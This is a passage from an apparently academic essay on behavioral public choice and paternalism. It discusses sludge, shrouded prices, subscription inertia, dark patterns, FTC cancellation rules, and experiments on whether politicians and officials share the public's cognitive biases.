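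Even a slight effect could matter if the nudge itself does little good. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined 126 trials by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people. The nudges' average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic journals, which tend to publish successful trials.

Rizzo and Whitman fear that nudges lead to taxes, while Chater and Loewenstein fear that nudges prevent them. Both could be right at different times, since a nudge may delay a tax while people expect it to work and help to bring one about once it fails. In 2010 Loewenstein and the physician Peter Ubel wrote in *The New York Times* that calorie counts on menus had barely changed what people ate, and that unhealthy food should therefore cost more relative to healthy food. Rizzo and Whitman cite the article as an example of the slippery slope from nudges to taxes.

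If a nudge makes a tax less likely, *p*₁ is smaller than *p*₀, and the slope risk in the formula becomes a benefit to anyone who thinks the tax would do harm. A critic who opposes soda taxes should therefore welcome nudges that displace them, though this displacement worries Chater and Loewenstein.

### Capture without nudges

Interest groups also capture hard policies and decisions to do nothing. The laws that stop cities from banning plastic bags are ordinary statutes. Where no such law exists, the industry benefits just as much if the legislature never discusses plastic bags. A captured mandate can do more damage than a captured nudge because people can't opt out of it.

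But an opt-out protects only the people who use it. A company that profits when people stay with the default has a reason to lobby for a longer opt-out form, and Schubert thinks policymakers are also tempted to make nudges less transparent so that fewer people opt out.

Defenders of behavioral policy can fairly object that distrust of government is no reason to single it out. If officials serve whoever lobbies them hardest, their food safety rules are suspect too. A better argument for singling it out is that outsiders have more trouble telling when an interest group has captured it. When a weak food safety rule fails, people fall ill and reporters can count them. But if a fund company lobbies for a default contribution of 6 percent when 4 percent would suit most workers better, its lobbyist can say that workers would choose 6 percent if they thought clearly, which is hard to disprove.

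## The reply that firms exploit biases when governments do nothing

Employers and fund companies will choose pension defaults even if no legislature passes a law about them. Defenders of paternalism think its critics overlook this. The critics compare biased officials with people who choose for themselves, but sellers have usually arranged the choice already, and some of them earn more when their customers make mistakes. The critics' objection about officials' incentives therefore applies to firms too, and the relevant comparison is between officials and sellers.

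### Sludge and useful friction

A company can use behavioral economists' findings about defaults and inertia for its own ends. Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, called this "nudging for evil" and named the result sludge. His example was a London newspaper that offered him a month's trial for £1. The subscription would then renew automatically, and to cancel he had to phone London during British office hours and give 15 days' notice. In Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, he defined sludge by its "friction and bad intentions."

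Sunstein's *Sludge Audits* drops the second condition and counts any excessive or unjustified friction as sludge. This definition is more practical, because an outsider can time how long a cancellation takes but can't easily prove why the company made it so slow. It also covers a nine-page form that a clinic keeps only because nobody has thought to shorten it. On either definition, sludge makes it harder for people to do what is good for them.

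Other friction is useful. A phone that asks twice before erasing all its photos helps prevent people from losing them by accident. Comparing the effort of joining with the effort of leaving is a quick but unreliable test for sludge, since erasing a thousand photos ought to take more effort than taking one. The same friction can also be useful to one person and sludge to another. A waiting period before workers can leave a savings plan helps someone who panics when the market falls but harms someone who needs the money to pay credit card debts.

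### Why competition may not expose hidden prices

Economists often expect a rival to stop a firm from exploiting its customers. Doerfler reports Sunstein himself making a version of this argument. If a car dealer's standard package includes expensive features that customers don't need, another dealer can win them over with a more sensible one. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, work out when rivals fail to stop the exploitation.

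Their example is a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Naive guests look only at the room price when they book, then spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing to provide. Informed guests expect these charges and avoid them, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10. Competition forces hotels to break even, so if all guests were naive, hotels would charge $80 for the room.

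Suppose instead that 60 percent of guests are naive. A hotel then collects an average of $12 in extras per guest and can charge $88 for the room. A naive guest pays $108 altogether, while an informed guest pays $88 and puts up with $10 of inconvenience, for a total of $98.

Now a rival opens with free extras, charges the true cost of $100, and advertises what the other hotels charge for parking. Naive guests who notice the advertisement learn that they have been paying $108, but they also learn to avoid the extras. That brings their cost at the old hotel down to $98, so they stay there and the rival gains no customers. The rival could attract them by charging $97, but it would lose $3 on every room. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

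In general, let *c* be the cost of the room, *a* the price of the extras, *e* the cost of avoiding them and *α* the share of naive guests. The room price is *c* − *αa*, and an informed guest's total is *c* − *αa* + *e*. That total is below *c*, the honest hotel's price, whenever *α* > *e*/*a*, which here is one half. If only 40 percent of guests were naive, the room would cost $92 and an informed guest's total would be $102, so the honest hotel would attract the informed guests. Competition can therefore remove hidden prices only if enough buyers already know about them or avoiding them is expensive.

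The hotels make no extra profit from this, because competition passes the naive guests' money on to the informed guests, who have no reason to complain. If 60 percent of guests are naive, a rule that made every hotel charge $100 with extras included would save each naive guest $8 and cost each informed guest $2. The total gains would be six times the total losses (0.6 × $8 against 0.4 × $2), so the rule would easily pass the test of asymmetric paternalism, provided officials had the figures roughly right.

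Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that buyers are this uninformed. Only 3 percent of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer, and half the respondents in a British survey knew nothing about their own bank's fees for common services. But customers also learn, and they pay less in such bank fees the longer they have had an account. Gabaix and Laibson answer that new naive customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees. This supports the model's assumption about buyers, but it doesn't show how often an honest rival has tried to educate them and failed.

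### Subscriptions that outlast their usefulness

Subscriptions normally continue until they are cancelled, but when a credit card expires, the subscription usually lapses unless the subscriber enters the new card's details. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used card replacements to find out how many subscribers would stay if they had to decide. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services, using records from a payment card network for 2017 to 2021.

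The services lost about 2 percent of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8 percent in each of the two months around a card's replacement. Spending on groceries and gas returned fully to its old level on the new cards, so people don't seem to have moved their spending elsewhere.

The researchers then estimated two models. In the first, people forget about their subscriptions, and on average only 18 percent think about a given one in any month. Forgetting raises the services' revenue by 14 to 230 percent, with an average of 87 percent. At the service with the largest increase, subscribers stayed for 14.2 months on average and would have stayed for 3.9 if they had been paying attention. In the second model, people remember their subscriptions but find canceling a chore, which raises revenue by 120 percent on average.

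Einav and his colleagues suspect that forgetting matters more, but they can't tell from their data. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the study, Strulov-Shlain agrees that many subscribers would rather not be customers but calls it "unclear just how bad" this is. Someone who lets a service lapse because her new card is in another room may still have wanted it, and about a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months came back during the study. People may also foresee that they will forget. In a newspaper experiment that Strulov-Shlain ran with Klaus Miller and Navdeep Sahni, fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically. Einav and his colleagues take the number of sign-ups as given, so they may overstate what firms gain from inertia.

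The inertia that keeps subscribers paying also keeps workers in a pension plan their employer chose as the default. A critic who doubts that workers have accepted the default just because they never left it should also doubt that subscribers who don't cancel have agreed to another month of charges.

### Pages that make refusal tiring

Other designs work on people who are paying attention. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested some in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). Dark patterns are interfaces that trick or pressure users. Nearly 2,000 American adults answered questions about privacy and then learned that they would join a data protection plan unless they declined. The plan was free at first and later had a monthly fee. When the page let people simply accept or decline, 11.3 percent accepted.

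A mildly manipulative version labeled acceptance "recommended", hid refusal behind a button for other options, and asked people who refused why they had done so. Acceptance rose to 25.8 percent. An aggressive version added screens about identity theft that people couldn't skip for several seconds, and 41.9 percent accepted. The price, $2.99 or $8.99 a month, made little difference to acceptance.

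The plan was fictitious, so nobody had to pay for it. Even so, the results cast doubt on whether reputation can discipline firms. The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one did not, even though it more than doubled acceptance, and customers can't punish a company for something that doesn't bother them. The mild version also worked better on less educated people, who may be less able to afford another monthly charge.

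### The fight over cancellation rules

The main American rule on such sales dates from 1973 and covers only clubs that announce each shipment in advance. According to the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), its staff estimated in 2024 that the rule applied to just 25 sellers. A 2010 law known as ROSCA does more by requiring online sellers to disclose the important terms before they take billing details, get express consent, and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

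In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further with a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made canceling at least as easy as signing up. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agency was receiving nearly 70 complaints a day about subscriptions and similar charges, up from 42 in 2021. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply. The court objected only to the procedure, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with an economic impact above $100 million. This analysis weighs a rule's benefits and costs against those of the alternatives, which is close to what proponents of behavioral public choice demand of paternalists.

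The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking in March 2026. Its notice contained no draft rule, and Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the agency asked whether a new rule was necessary. In *I'm Not Dead Yet*, the law firm BCLP expects a "years-long process". New York City adopted its own rule without waiting for the FTC. Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, describe the same basic requirement, that canceling must be as easy as signing up.

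Meanwhile the FTC has used the older laws. It accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to leave. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to provide a clear way to decline Prime and an easy way to cancel it. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a network of apps accused of turning a $1.99 charge into $45 a month. In October 2026, according to *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026), the agency sent refunds to customers of Cleo AI, a cash advance app, over misleading claims and subscriptions that were hard to cancel.

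The European Commission plans a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would cover manipulative interfaces, addictive design and subscription traps. It consulted the public on the act in 2025. Regulators would have to distinguish manipulative pages from merely persuasive ones, which is harder than checking whether a cancel button works.

### What markets and honest dealing can fix

Critics of paternalism think people correct most of their mistakes without a regulator. In *The Dangerous Allure of Libertarian Paternalism*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein (2018) recalls a puzzle that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put to a seminar in 1977. Pilots face flak two thirds of the time and fire the rest, and they can wear a jacket that protects against one or the other. Epstein blurted out that they should wear each jacket in proportion to the danger. That protects a pilot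 only five ninths of the time, compared with two thirds if he always wears the flak jacket. Epstein never made the mistake again after someone explained it to him, and only one person in a group has to spot such a mistake. People also hire agents and brokers to do what they do badly themselves.

Epstein is right about puzzles, but nobody tells customers about subscriptions they have forgotten, and the company that could do so profits from keeping quiet. Some outsiders help. Several apps find and cancel unwanted subscriptions, though Einav and colleagues note that these apps also charge by subscription. Card networks have more power. According to Rijo, Visa has since 2020 required merchants with free trials to send customers a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge, and Mastercard wants cancellation instructions on the receipt for every payment. Both networks acted years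 before the FTC's rule and without any theory of what customers ought to buy.

Reputation seems a weaker safeguard. The FTC lists Amazon, Adobe, Uber and Instacart, which all had good reputations to protect, among the companies it has taken to court over such charges. The accusations alone don't prove wrongdoing, but they suggest that a famous brand isn't enough to prevent it.

Epstein wants the law to concentrate on fraud and otherwise let people bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Much of the FTC's work fits this view. For example, a firm whose cancel button doesn't work has broken a promise, and officials can punish it without knowing what the customer prefers. Such enforcement largely avoids both the knowledge problem and paternalism.

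Even an honest company that discloses every term and offers one-click cancellation can collect from people who haven't thought about their subscription for a year. Einav and his colleagues estimate that requiring subscribers to choose again every six months would cut the extra revenue from inattention by 45 percent. Such a rule would be paternalistic, because it would override a term that customers had accepted, and it would end some subscriptions that people wanted to keep. The FTC official Christopher Mufarrige, quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule*, counts "uninterrupted service" among the benefits of automatic renewal, which would presumably matter to someone who relies on a monitored burglar alarm. A regular reminder would carry less risk, and a regulator could test whether it worked before requiring more.

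### Governments make sludge too

Governments, like companies, impose tiresome forms, such as applications for disability benefits. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the burdens of dealing with a government into learning what is available, complying with the paperwork, and enduring the stress and stigma. They argue that politicians often choose these burdens deliberately, to shrink a program without voting to cut it. Sunstein cites an official estimate that Americans spent 9.78 billion hours on federal paperwork in 2015, or about 30 hours per resident.

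In 2018, for example, Arkansas began requiring some people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor, to report 80 hours of work or similar activity a month, at first through a website that closed every night. About 18,000 people lost their coverage within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found no increase in employment and estimated that more than 95 percent of the people the policy covered already met the requirement or should have been exempt. The state presented the rule as encouragement to work, so it was arguably a paternalist policy that failed because of sludge.

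A customer who hates a company's cancellation page can avoid that company next time, while a Medicaid patient would have to move to another state. This difference supports the critics' distrust of officials, but it doesn't excuse the company. It also suggests that public benefits need a counterpart to the FTC's test that leaving should be as easy as joining, because with benefits the difficulty is usually enrolling.

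### Whether a million people are still expensive to fool

In 2006, Glaeser argued that a firm can mislead one official more cheaply than it can mislead many consumers. He had advertising in mind. But a confusing cancellation page costs about the same to build whether a thousand customers or a million have to get through it. It also doesn't have to convince anyone, whereas the firm in his model has to change what people believe.

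In the earlier example, 100 consumers cost ten times as much to mislead as one official and erred a tenth as often. If software reduced the cost to twice as much, their probability of error would rise from 0.08 to 0.4. If the costs were equal, it would be 0.8, the same as the official's, and consumers would have no advantage on this point.

Firms find it harder to change beliefs cheaply, even with good data. In a 2017 study, Sandra Matz and colleagues matched a beauty retailer's Facebook advertisements to women's personalities, which they inferred from pages the women had liked. Women who saw a matching advertisement were about 50 percent more likely to buy. But the campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 people. Other researchers objected that Facebook's software had helped decide who saw which advertisement, so differences between the audiences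 may explain part of the result.

Targeting may do more harm by identifying naive customers than by persuading anyone. Gabaix and Laibson assume that hotels can't tell their guests apart. At a room price of $88, a hotel earns $8 on each naive guest and loses $12 on each informed one. If only one hotel could recognize naive guests from their browsing history, it would accept them and tell the others it was full. Its rivals, left with more informed guests, would have to raise their prices, and it could then raise its own. But if every hotel had the same data, they would compete for naive guests until the room price fell to $80. Those guests would then pay $100 in total, down from $108 before any hotel had the data. The danger is greatest when one company knows far more about its customers than its rivals do, as a large platform or a widely used AI assistant might.

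Software has also made it cheaper to mislead officials. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million public comments in a 2017 federal proceeding on internet regulation were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them. Glaeser's assumption therefore still seems reasonable for false claims about health, which a company must persuade people to believe. It is much weaker for subscriptions, where a company only needs people to forget to cancel.

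## Evidence on whether officials are as biased as the public

Critics of paternalism assume that officials have the same biases as consumers until there is evidence otherwise. Researchers have tested that assumption by giving politicians and civil servants the puzzles psychologists usually give to students. On most of these puzzles, officials make the same mistakes as other people, about as often. The evidence that they reason worse is weaker than some of the researchers' summaries suggest, and there is only a little evidence that they reason better.

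### Four tasks for sitting politicians

For *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Interviewers met the politicians in person and handed them a tablet or laptop, while several thousand citizens answered the same questions online, as two of the team explain in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018). The researchers concluded that politicians are "as or more subject to common choice anomalies". The figures in their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* are better evidence that politicians are as prone to these anomalies as citizens than that they are more prone.

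| Task | Politicians and citizens tested | Measure | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 154 and 1,557 | Shift toward a gamble when the wording mentions deaths | 39 points | 35 points |
| Status quo | 377 and 4,375 | Share choosing whichever plan was current policy | 67% | 64% |
| Time | 211 and 1,538 | Average sum for which they would wait two years | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |
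| Loan program | 382 and 4,415 | Share voting to extend it | 84% | 71% |

The framing task comes from Tversky and Kahneman. A disease threatens a group of people, and the government can choose a treatment that will certainly save a third of them or a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people each option would save, and others read how many would die. The outcomes are the same, but both politicians and the public were far more willing to gamble when they read about deaths. The increase was 39 points among politicians and 35 among the public, but with only 154 politicians, this difference could easily be chance. The true effect could be anywhere from about 11 points smaller among politicians to 19 points larger.

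In the status quo task, participants chose between a plan with 3 percent growth and a 3 percent budget deficit and a plan with 5 percent growth and a 5 percent deficit. Each plan was presented as the current policy to about half of them. Without status quo bias, about half of participants would choose the current plan, whichever plan was more popular. Both groups clearly favored the current plan, and the 3-point difference between them could also be due to chance.

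The time task offered $10 million for a community center in six months or a larger sum in two years. Politicians accepted a slightly smaller sum for waiting than citizens did, so if anything they were a little more patient, although Sheffer and Loewen say that politicians discount the future at least as steeply. These averages exclude people who answered inconsistently, about half of the citizens and about 30 percent of the politicians. The politicians may have been more consistent because they were more careful, or because it is harder to click through a survey with an interviewer in the room.

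Only the loan program produced a clear difference, which Sheffer and colleagues take as a sign that politicians are more prone to the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. In their scenario, a government put $500 million into small-business loans five years ago and has recovered either $450 million or $300 million. The department in charge wants another $100 million and projects that the program will then return the new money and the whole shortfall. A legislator who believes that forecast should vote yes regardless of past losses, because $100 million would bring back $150 million or $300 million.

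Among the politicians, 86 percent voted to extend the program after the small loss and 81 percent after the large one, a difference that could be due to chance. The sunk-cost fallacy should have made them more likely to extend it after the larger loss. They may have trusted the department's forecast more than citizens did, or they may just like government programs more, although even the politicians who opposed government intervention voted for the extension 81 percent of the time. Trusting a department's forecasts too much would be a serious fault in a legislator, but a different one from the sunk-cost fallacy.

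### How aid officials read a table

Civil servants do much of the work on the rules that politicians pass. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 professional staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development, which ran Britain's foreign aid. Their main test, adapted from an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, was for confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

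Each participant saw a table of results and chose which of two conclusions it supported. For some of them the table concerned a new skin cream. These invented numbers follow the same pattern:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 220 | 80 |
| Did not use it | 100 | 20 |

To answer correctly, a reader has to compare the share of users who improved (220 of 300, or 73 percent) with the share of nonusers who improved (100 of 120, or 83 percent). People who used the cream were less likely to get better. A hasty reader may conclude that the cream works after noticing only that most users improved (220 against 80), or that more users than nonusers improved (220 against 100).

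Most participants saw the same numbers with different labels. The rows showed places that had or hadn't raised the minimum wage, and the columns showed whether the incomes of the poorest 40 percent had risen or fallen. The researchers also switched the column labels for about half the participants, so that a higher minimum wage appeared to help the poor in one version and hurt them in the other.

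The staff read the skin cream table correctly 65 percent of the time and the minimum wage table correctly 45 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They placed themselves on a ten-point scale from wanting more equal incomes to wanting larger differences as an incentive. The strongest egalitarians were 6.3 percentage points less likely than staff in the middle of the scale to read the minimum wage table correctly when it showed a higher minimum wage hurting the poor. Those most in favor of inequality were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly when it showed the opposite. Views about income had no detectable effect on how they read the skin cream table.

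The 20-point gap between the two topics is larger but harder to interpret. The minimum wage story involved local governments and mobile capital, while the skin cream story described a simple trial, so some people may have made more mistakes on the minimum wage story because it gave them more to think about. The link with people's own views is hard to explain by this difference in complexity, though it is fairly small.

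The results don't support Blumenthal's claim that experts are less biased within their own fields. Staff who worked on poverty read the minimum wage table no more accurately than their colleagues did. People with economics degrees read both tables more accurately than others, but their accuracy fell about as much as everyone else's when the subject changed.

The same staff took a version of the disease puzzle while Ebola was spreading in West Africa. When the options mentioned lives saved, 22 percent chose the gamble, compared with 65 percent when the options mentioned deaths. The difference was 43 points, against 50 among Tversky and Kahneman's original participants. Banuri and colleagues didn't test the public alongside the staff, so they can show that professionals have these biases but not whether they have more or less of them than other people.

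The World Bank's *Policy professionals can’t defeat their own biases* also reports a sunk-cost question from the same survey. The staff considered a $500 million project that was unlikely to achieve anything because policies had changed. On average, they put the likelihood of releasing the rest of the money at 40 percent if the project had already used 30 percent of its budget, and at 49 percent if it had used 70 percent. The difference could reflect either the sunk-cost fallacy or the lower cost of finishing the project at the later stage. Finishing would cost another $350 million at the earlier stage but only $150 million at the later one, so even someone who ignored past spending might be more willing to finish it later.

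### Whether explaining or discussing an answer helps

Blumenthal also argues that experts reason better because they have to defend their conclusions to colleagues. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested a similar idea on 889 Danish city councilors and 2,109 citizens. Participants used a table to compare two providers of elderly care. One had satisfied 83.0 percent of its clients and the other 74.7 percent, but the table gave only raw numbers, so participants had to calculate the percentages themselves.

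When the providers were called A and B, people's politics didn't affect their answers. When one was labeled municipal and the other private, councilors and citizens both made more mistakes if the correct answer clashed with their views on privatization. This study, at least, had a proper comparison group, the citizens, who showed the same bias as the councilors.

The researchers then required some participants to justify their answers, which led citizens to rely less on their political views and councilors to rely on them more. A separate experiment found that both groups studied the information harder when they expected to explain themselves, so laziness doesn't explain the councilors' response. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians have a stronger incentive to stay consistent, since voters punish them for changing their minds. A legislator who has spent ten years defending municipal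 care homes can't easily announce that the private one is better.

Civil servants have made no such promises to voters, so having to explain their reasons may help them more. Banuri and colleagues tested something similar with 81 of the British department's economists at an annual retreat. The economists answered alone in the morning, then discussed the same questions in pairs in the afternoon. A few people left early, leaving 39 pairs. Accuracy on the minimum wage table rose by 12 percent, but the framing effect was as large as before. The World Bank also reports that discussion removed the sunk-cost effect, a result missing from Banuri and colleagues' 2019 paper.

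Banuri and colleagues suspect that discussion helps when one partner can show the other the right answer. The disease puzzle has no right answer, because a person can reasonably prefer either treatment. Discussion may also have failed to help with that puzzle because both partners had read the same version, so neither had seen the choice described the other way. Discussion may not explain all of the improvement on the table, since the economists had already seen it that morning and some may have worked out the answer by themselves over lunch.

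### What 162 comparisons show

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies, each of which ran the same experiment on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and on ordinary people. The studies contained 162 treatment effects, each measuring how far a change in a question moved people's answers. In 39 cases, the effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the public. With so many tests, about eight differences would look significant by chance even if the groups were identical. After a correction for this, 19 differences remained significant, or 12 percent of the 162 comparisons.

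Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed Kertzer's general finding but doubted how much it proves. They removed 23 effects that were placebos, unrelated to politics or otherwise unsuitable, and combined others that were nearly the same. The share of significant differences then rose to 23 percent.

A more serious objection from Guntermann and Lenz is that most of the experiments may not have worked. If a change in wording moves neither politicians nor voters, the two groups will look alike however differently they think. Of the 139 effects that Guntermann and Lenz kept, only 28 were significant among the public and 30 among elites. Elites and the public differed in 43 percent of the cases where the effect was significant among the public, and in 63 percent of those where it was significant among elites.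 The 63 percent probably overstates the gap. Most elite samples are small, so an estimated effect among elites usually has to be large to be significant, and selecting large estimates also tends to select cases where elites differ from the public.

Their results on well-established psychological biases are more useful for the debate about paternalism. Combining similar effects left 90 comparisons, 24 of which concerned these biases. Before the correction for multiple tests, elites and the public differed in 5 of those 24, compared with 27 of the other 66. Elites may well respond differently to political information, but the best guess is that they show the familiar biases about as much as everyone else.

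One experiment, which did not test a familiar bias, bears on the fear that public alarm sways officials. Peez, in *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, asked 253 staff members of the US executive branch and 1,004 ordinary Americans whether they would support tougher sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Some were first told about a poll in which 80 percent of the public was in favor. This raised support by 15.6 percentage points among the public but only 8.3 among the staff. However, the staff had less room to move, because 68 percent of those not told about the poll supported the sanctions, compared with 55 percent of the public. The gaps also shrank when Peez compared the staff with citizens of a similar background.

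### Signs of better judgment

Politicians aren't a random sample of the population. *In a league of their own* points out that they decide to run, a party picks them, and then voters do, a process that might favor people who make fewer mistakes. The chapter draws on an experiment with 211 Dutch local politicians and 260 students. In one task, participants read about a woman called Vera who sounds like a feminist. People often judge such a woman more likely to be a feminist bank employee than a bank employee, which is impossible, because every feminist bank employee is a bank employee. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction error.

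The politicians made the error in two of the three scenarios, and in another task they neglected the scale of an event when judging how likely it was. The researchers think a flaw in their design may explain why the error didn't appear in the third scenario. Overall, the politicians' judgments were much like the students'. That doesn't establish how they compare with the public, since students are younger and more educated than most voters.

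The best evidence in officials' favor comes from people whose job is to judge risks. In *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*, Heerma van Voss tested more than half of the contributors to one European country's national risk assessment and a matched group of graduate students. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, both about national threats and in unrelated decisions, which is more than Blumenthal claimed for experts. But both groups had a strong tendency to think that other people were biased and they themselves were objective (a "bias blind spot"), which is worrying in anyone whose job might include correcting other people's choices.

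A short training session reduced confirmation bias in both groups. Because everyone took the training, though, some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies*, a 2026 study from the Inter-American Development Bank, avoids that problem. Researchers randomly assigned officials from Latin America and the Caribbean to take a seven-question test either before or after an online course in behavioral economics. Those tested afterward scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average official who had finished the course did better than about 81 percent of those who hadn't started. Part of the test covered knowledge of behavioral economics, however, and people can learn about a bias without becoming less prone to it.

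### What officials think people want

Officials who reason well can still be wrong about what people want. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), the political scientist Alexander Furnas described a study he did with Timothy LaPira. They asked unelected American elites, including federal and state bureaucrats, lobbyists and journalists, for their own views on ten policies and for their estimates of public support. People who strongly favored a policy overestimated its support by about 12 percentage points, and people who strongly opposed one underestimated it by about as much.

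The pattern held across professions and parties. Furnas suspects that elites still estimate public opinion more accurately than the public does, but he and LaPira didn't ask members of the public for their estimates.

In foreign policy, elites make a different mistake by misjudging what the public thinks. Between 2004 and 2024, researchers asked 4,852 American foreign policy leaders to estimate public support for various policies and compared their estimates with the views of 13,687 ordinary Americans. The estimates were about right on only one of 24 questions. Leaders consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, even when they favored an active foreign policy themselves, so they weren't just assuming that others agreed with them. In one experiment, NATO's approval raised public support for a military intervention by 19 points, but leaders' estimates of that support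 rose by only 4. Ordinary people who were asked to guess in the same experiment did better than the leaders.

The clearest case in which elites did worse than the public involved judging public opinion on wars and treaties, not personal choices. An official can misjudge opinion about NATO and still know that most people would like more savings. But officials can look up a poll on NATO, and they have no poll that identifies which customers will regret buying a soda. If they misread the public where good data exist, they probably shouldn't be very confident in their guesses about private regrets.

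Correcting such mistakes may not change policy. In the same Niskanen Center episode, the political scientist Adam Thal reported that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially, and that giving them the right figures did little to change their opinions. However, Dewies, de-Wit and Reisch (2025), in *Assumptions about behaviour influence*, surveyed 1,015 Dutch public officials and found that their assumptions became more accurate after they received information about how people actually behave. Officials who thought that people cooperate readily and that behavior is easy to change tended to want more government intervention. Beliefs about people's self-control made no significant difference, which is odd if officials intervene mainly to make up for weak willpower.

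### From a survey answer to a government rule

All this evidence comes from surveys and tests, where people lose nothing by answering wrongly. Officials and the public could be equally biased in those answers even if Glaeser's theory is right that officials make more mistakes because they have less at stake. To test the theory, researchers would have to compare consumers spending their own money with officials making real rules.

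Officials who show as much bias as the public on a survey are also not necessarily as biased about a particular choice. An official writing a rule about soft drinks, for example, isn't deciding whether to buy one while thirsty. The same official may care too much about the next election, but that is a different mistake and may have nothing to do with soft drinks.

Government decisions usually involve many people, which doesn't always reduce bias. Suppose a committee of five aid officials votes on the disease puzzle, and each member responds to the wording as Banuri and colleagues' participants did. If the members read about lives saved, each has a 22 percent chance of choosing the gamble, and a majority will choose it only 7 percent of the time. If they read about deaths, each has a 65 percent chance, and a majority will choose it 76 percent of the time. The wording changes an individual's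 chance of choosing the gamble by 43 percentage points and the committee's by 69. Voting strengthens a bias that the members share, although it cancels out errors that differ from person to person. The committee would do better if some members received one version of the briefing paper and some the other.

Governments have more elaborate safeguards than a vote, such as peer review and cost-benefit analysis. These may catch mistakes that people make on surveys, but Banuri and colleagues say that policy professionals are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and burying doubtful assumptions in footnotes. A carefully reviewed document can therefore still reflect what the official believed at the start.

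*Behavioural Government*, by Britain's nudge unit, the Behavioural Insights Team, describes confirmation bias and framing effects among politicians and civil servants. But none of the experiments described here specifically tested the staff of nudge units or the regulators who write consumer rules, whose judgment matters most to the dispute. An agency could test them fairly cheaply by giving several teams the same figures, telling half the teams that the figures concern a proposed soda tax and the other half that they come from a trial of something dull, such as printer paper, and comparing their conclusions.

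## Experiments on how people restrict the choices of others

Even an official who interprets the data correctly must decide what is good for someone else, and may be tempted to apply her own standards instead of that person's. Economists have studied this temptation in experiments where participants can control a stranger's options but gain nothing by doing so.

### Three payment plans

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, gave 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne the role of choice architect. Each decided which of three payment plans a later participant, the chooser, could have. One of the menus looked like this:

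| Plan | Today | In six months | Architects who withheld it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 5.3% |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | 14.5% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | 31.4% |

The architects had to leave at least one plan available. They could give an opinion without removing a plan, by writing to the chooser or putting a red asterisk next to a plan they advised against. Their pay didn't depend on what the chooser got. They also couldn't spare him a struggle with temptation, because he ranked all three plans without knowing which were available and then received the available plan he had ranked highest.

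Across four such menus, architects withheld the least patient plan 32.7 percent of the time, the middle one 11.6 percent and the most patient one 5.1 percent. About 45 percent of architects consistently required some patience, and 38.3 percent never withheld anything. Each extra euro a plan cost the chooser overall made architects 2.9 percentage points more likely to withhold it.

Most architects meant well. When they could raise or cut another chooser's pay by €1 at no cost to themselves, 86.3 percent raised it. Architects who withheld a plan said this was better for the chooser 65 percent of the time and worse about a quarter of the time. Ambuehl and colleagues also measured these beliefs by having architects trade restrictions against changes in the chooser's pay. By that measure, architects saw a small benefit in their own restrictions, which could have been due to chance.

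The researchers also checked whether architects simply enjoyed being in control. They replaced the later payment with an experimental currency whose exchange rate only the chooser knew, so architects had no reason to disapprove of his taste. Architects then restricted the choice and called the restriction helpful in 11.7 percent of rounds, compared with 26.0 percent in the original version.

The architects had some reason to dislike the least patient plan. A chooser who takes it gives up €13 in six months to get €4 today, which is like borrowing at 225 percent interest over that period. He may not have calculated this, in which case removing the plan protects him from his own carelessness. Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on whether the restrictions made choosers better off.

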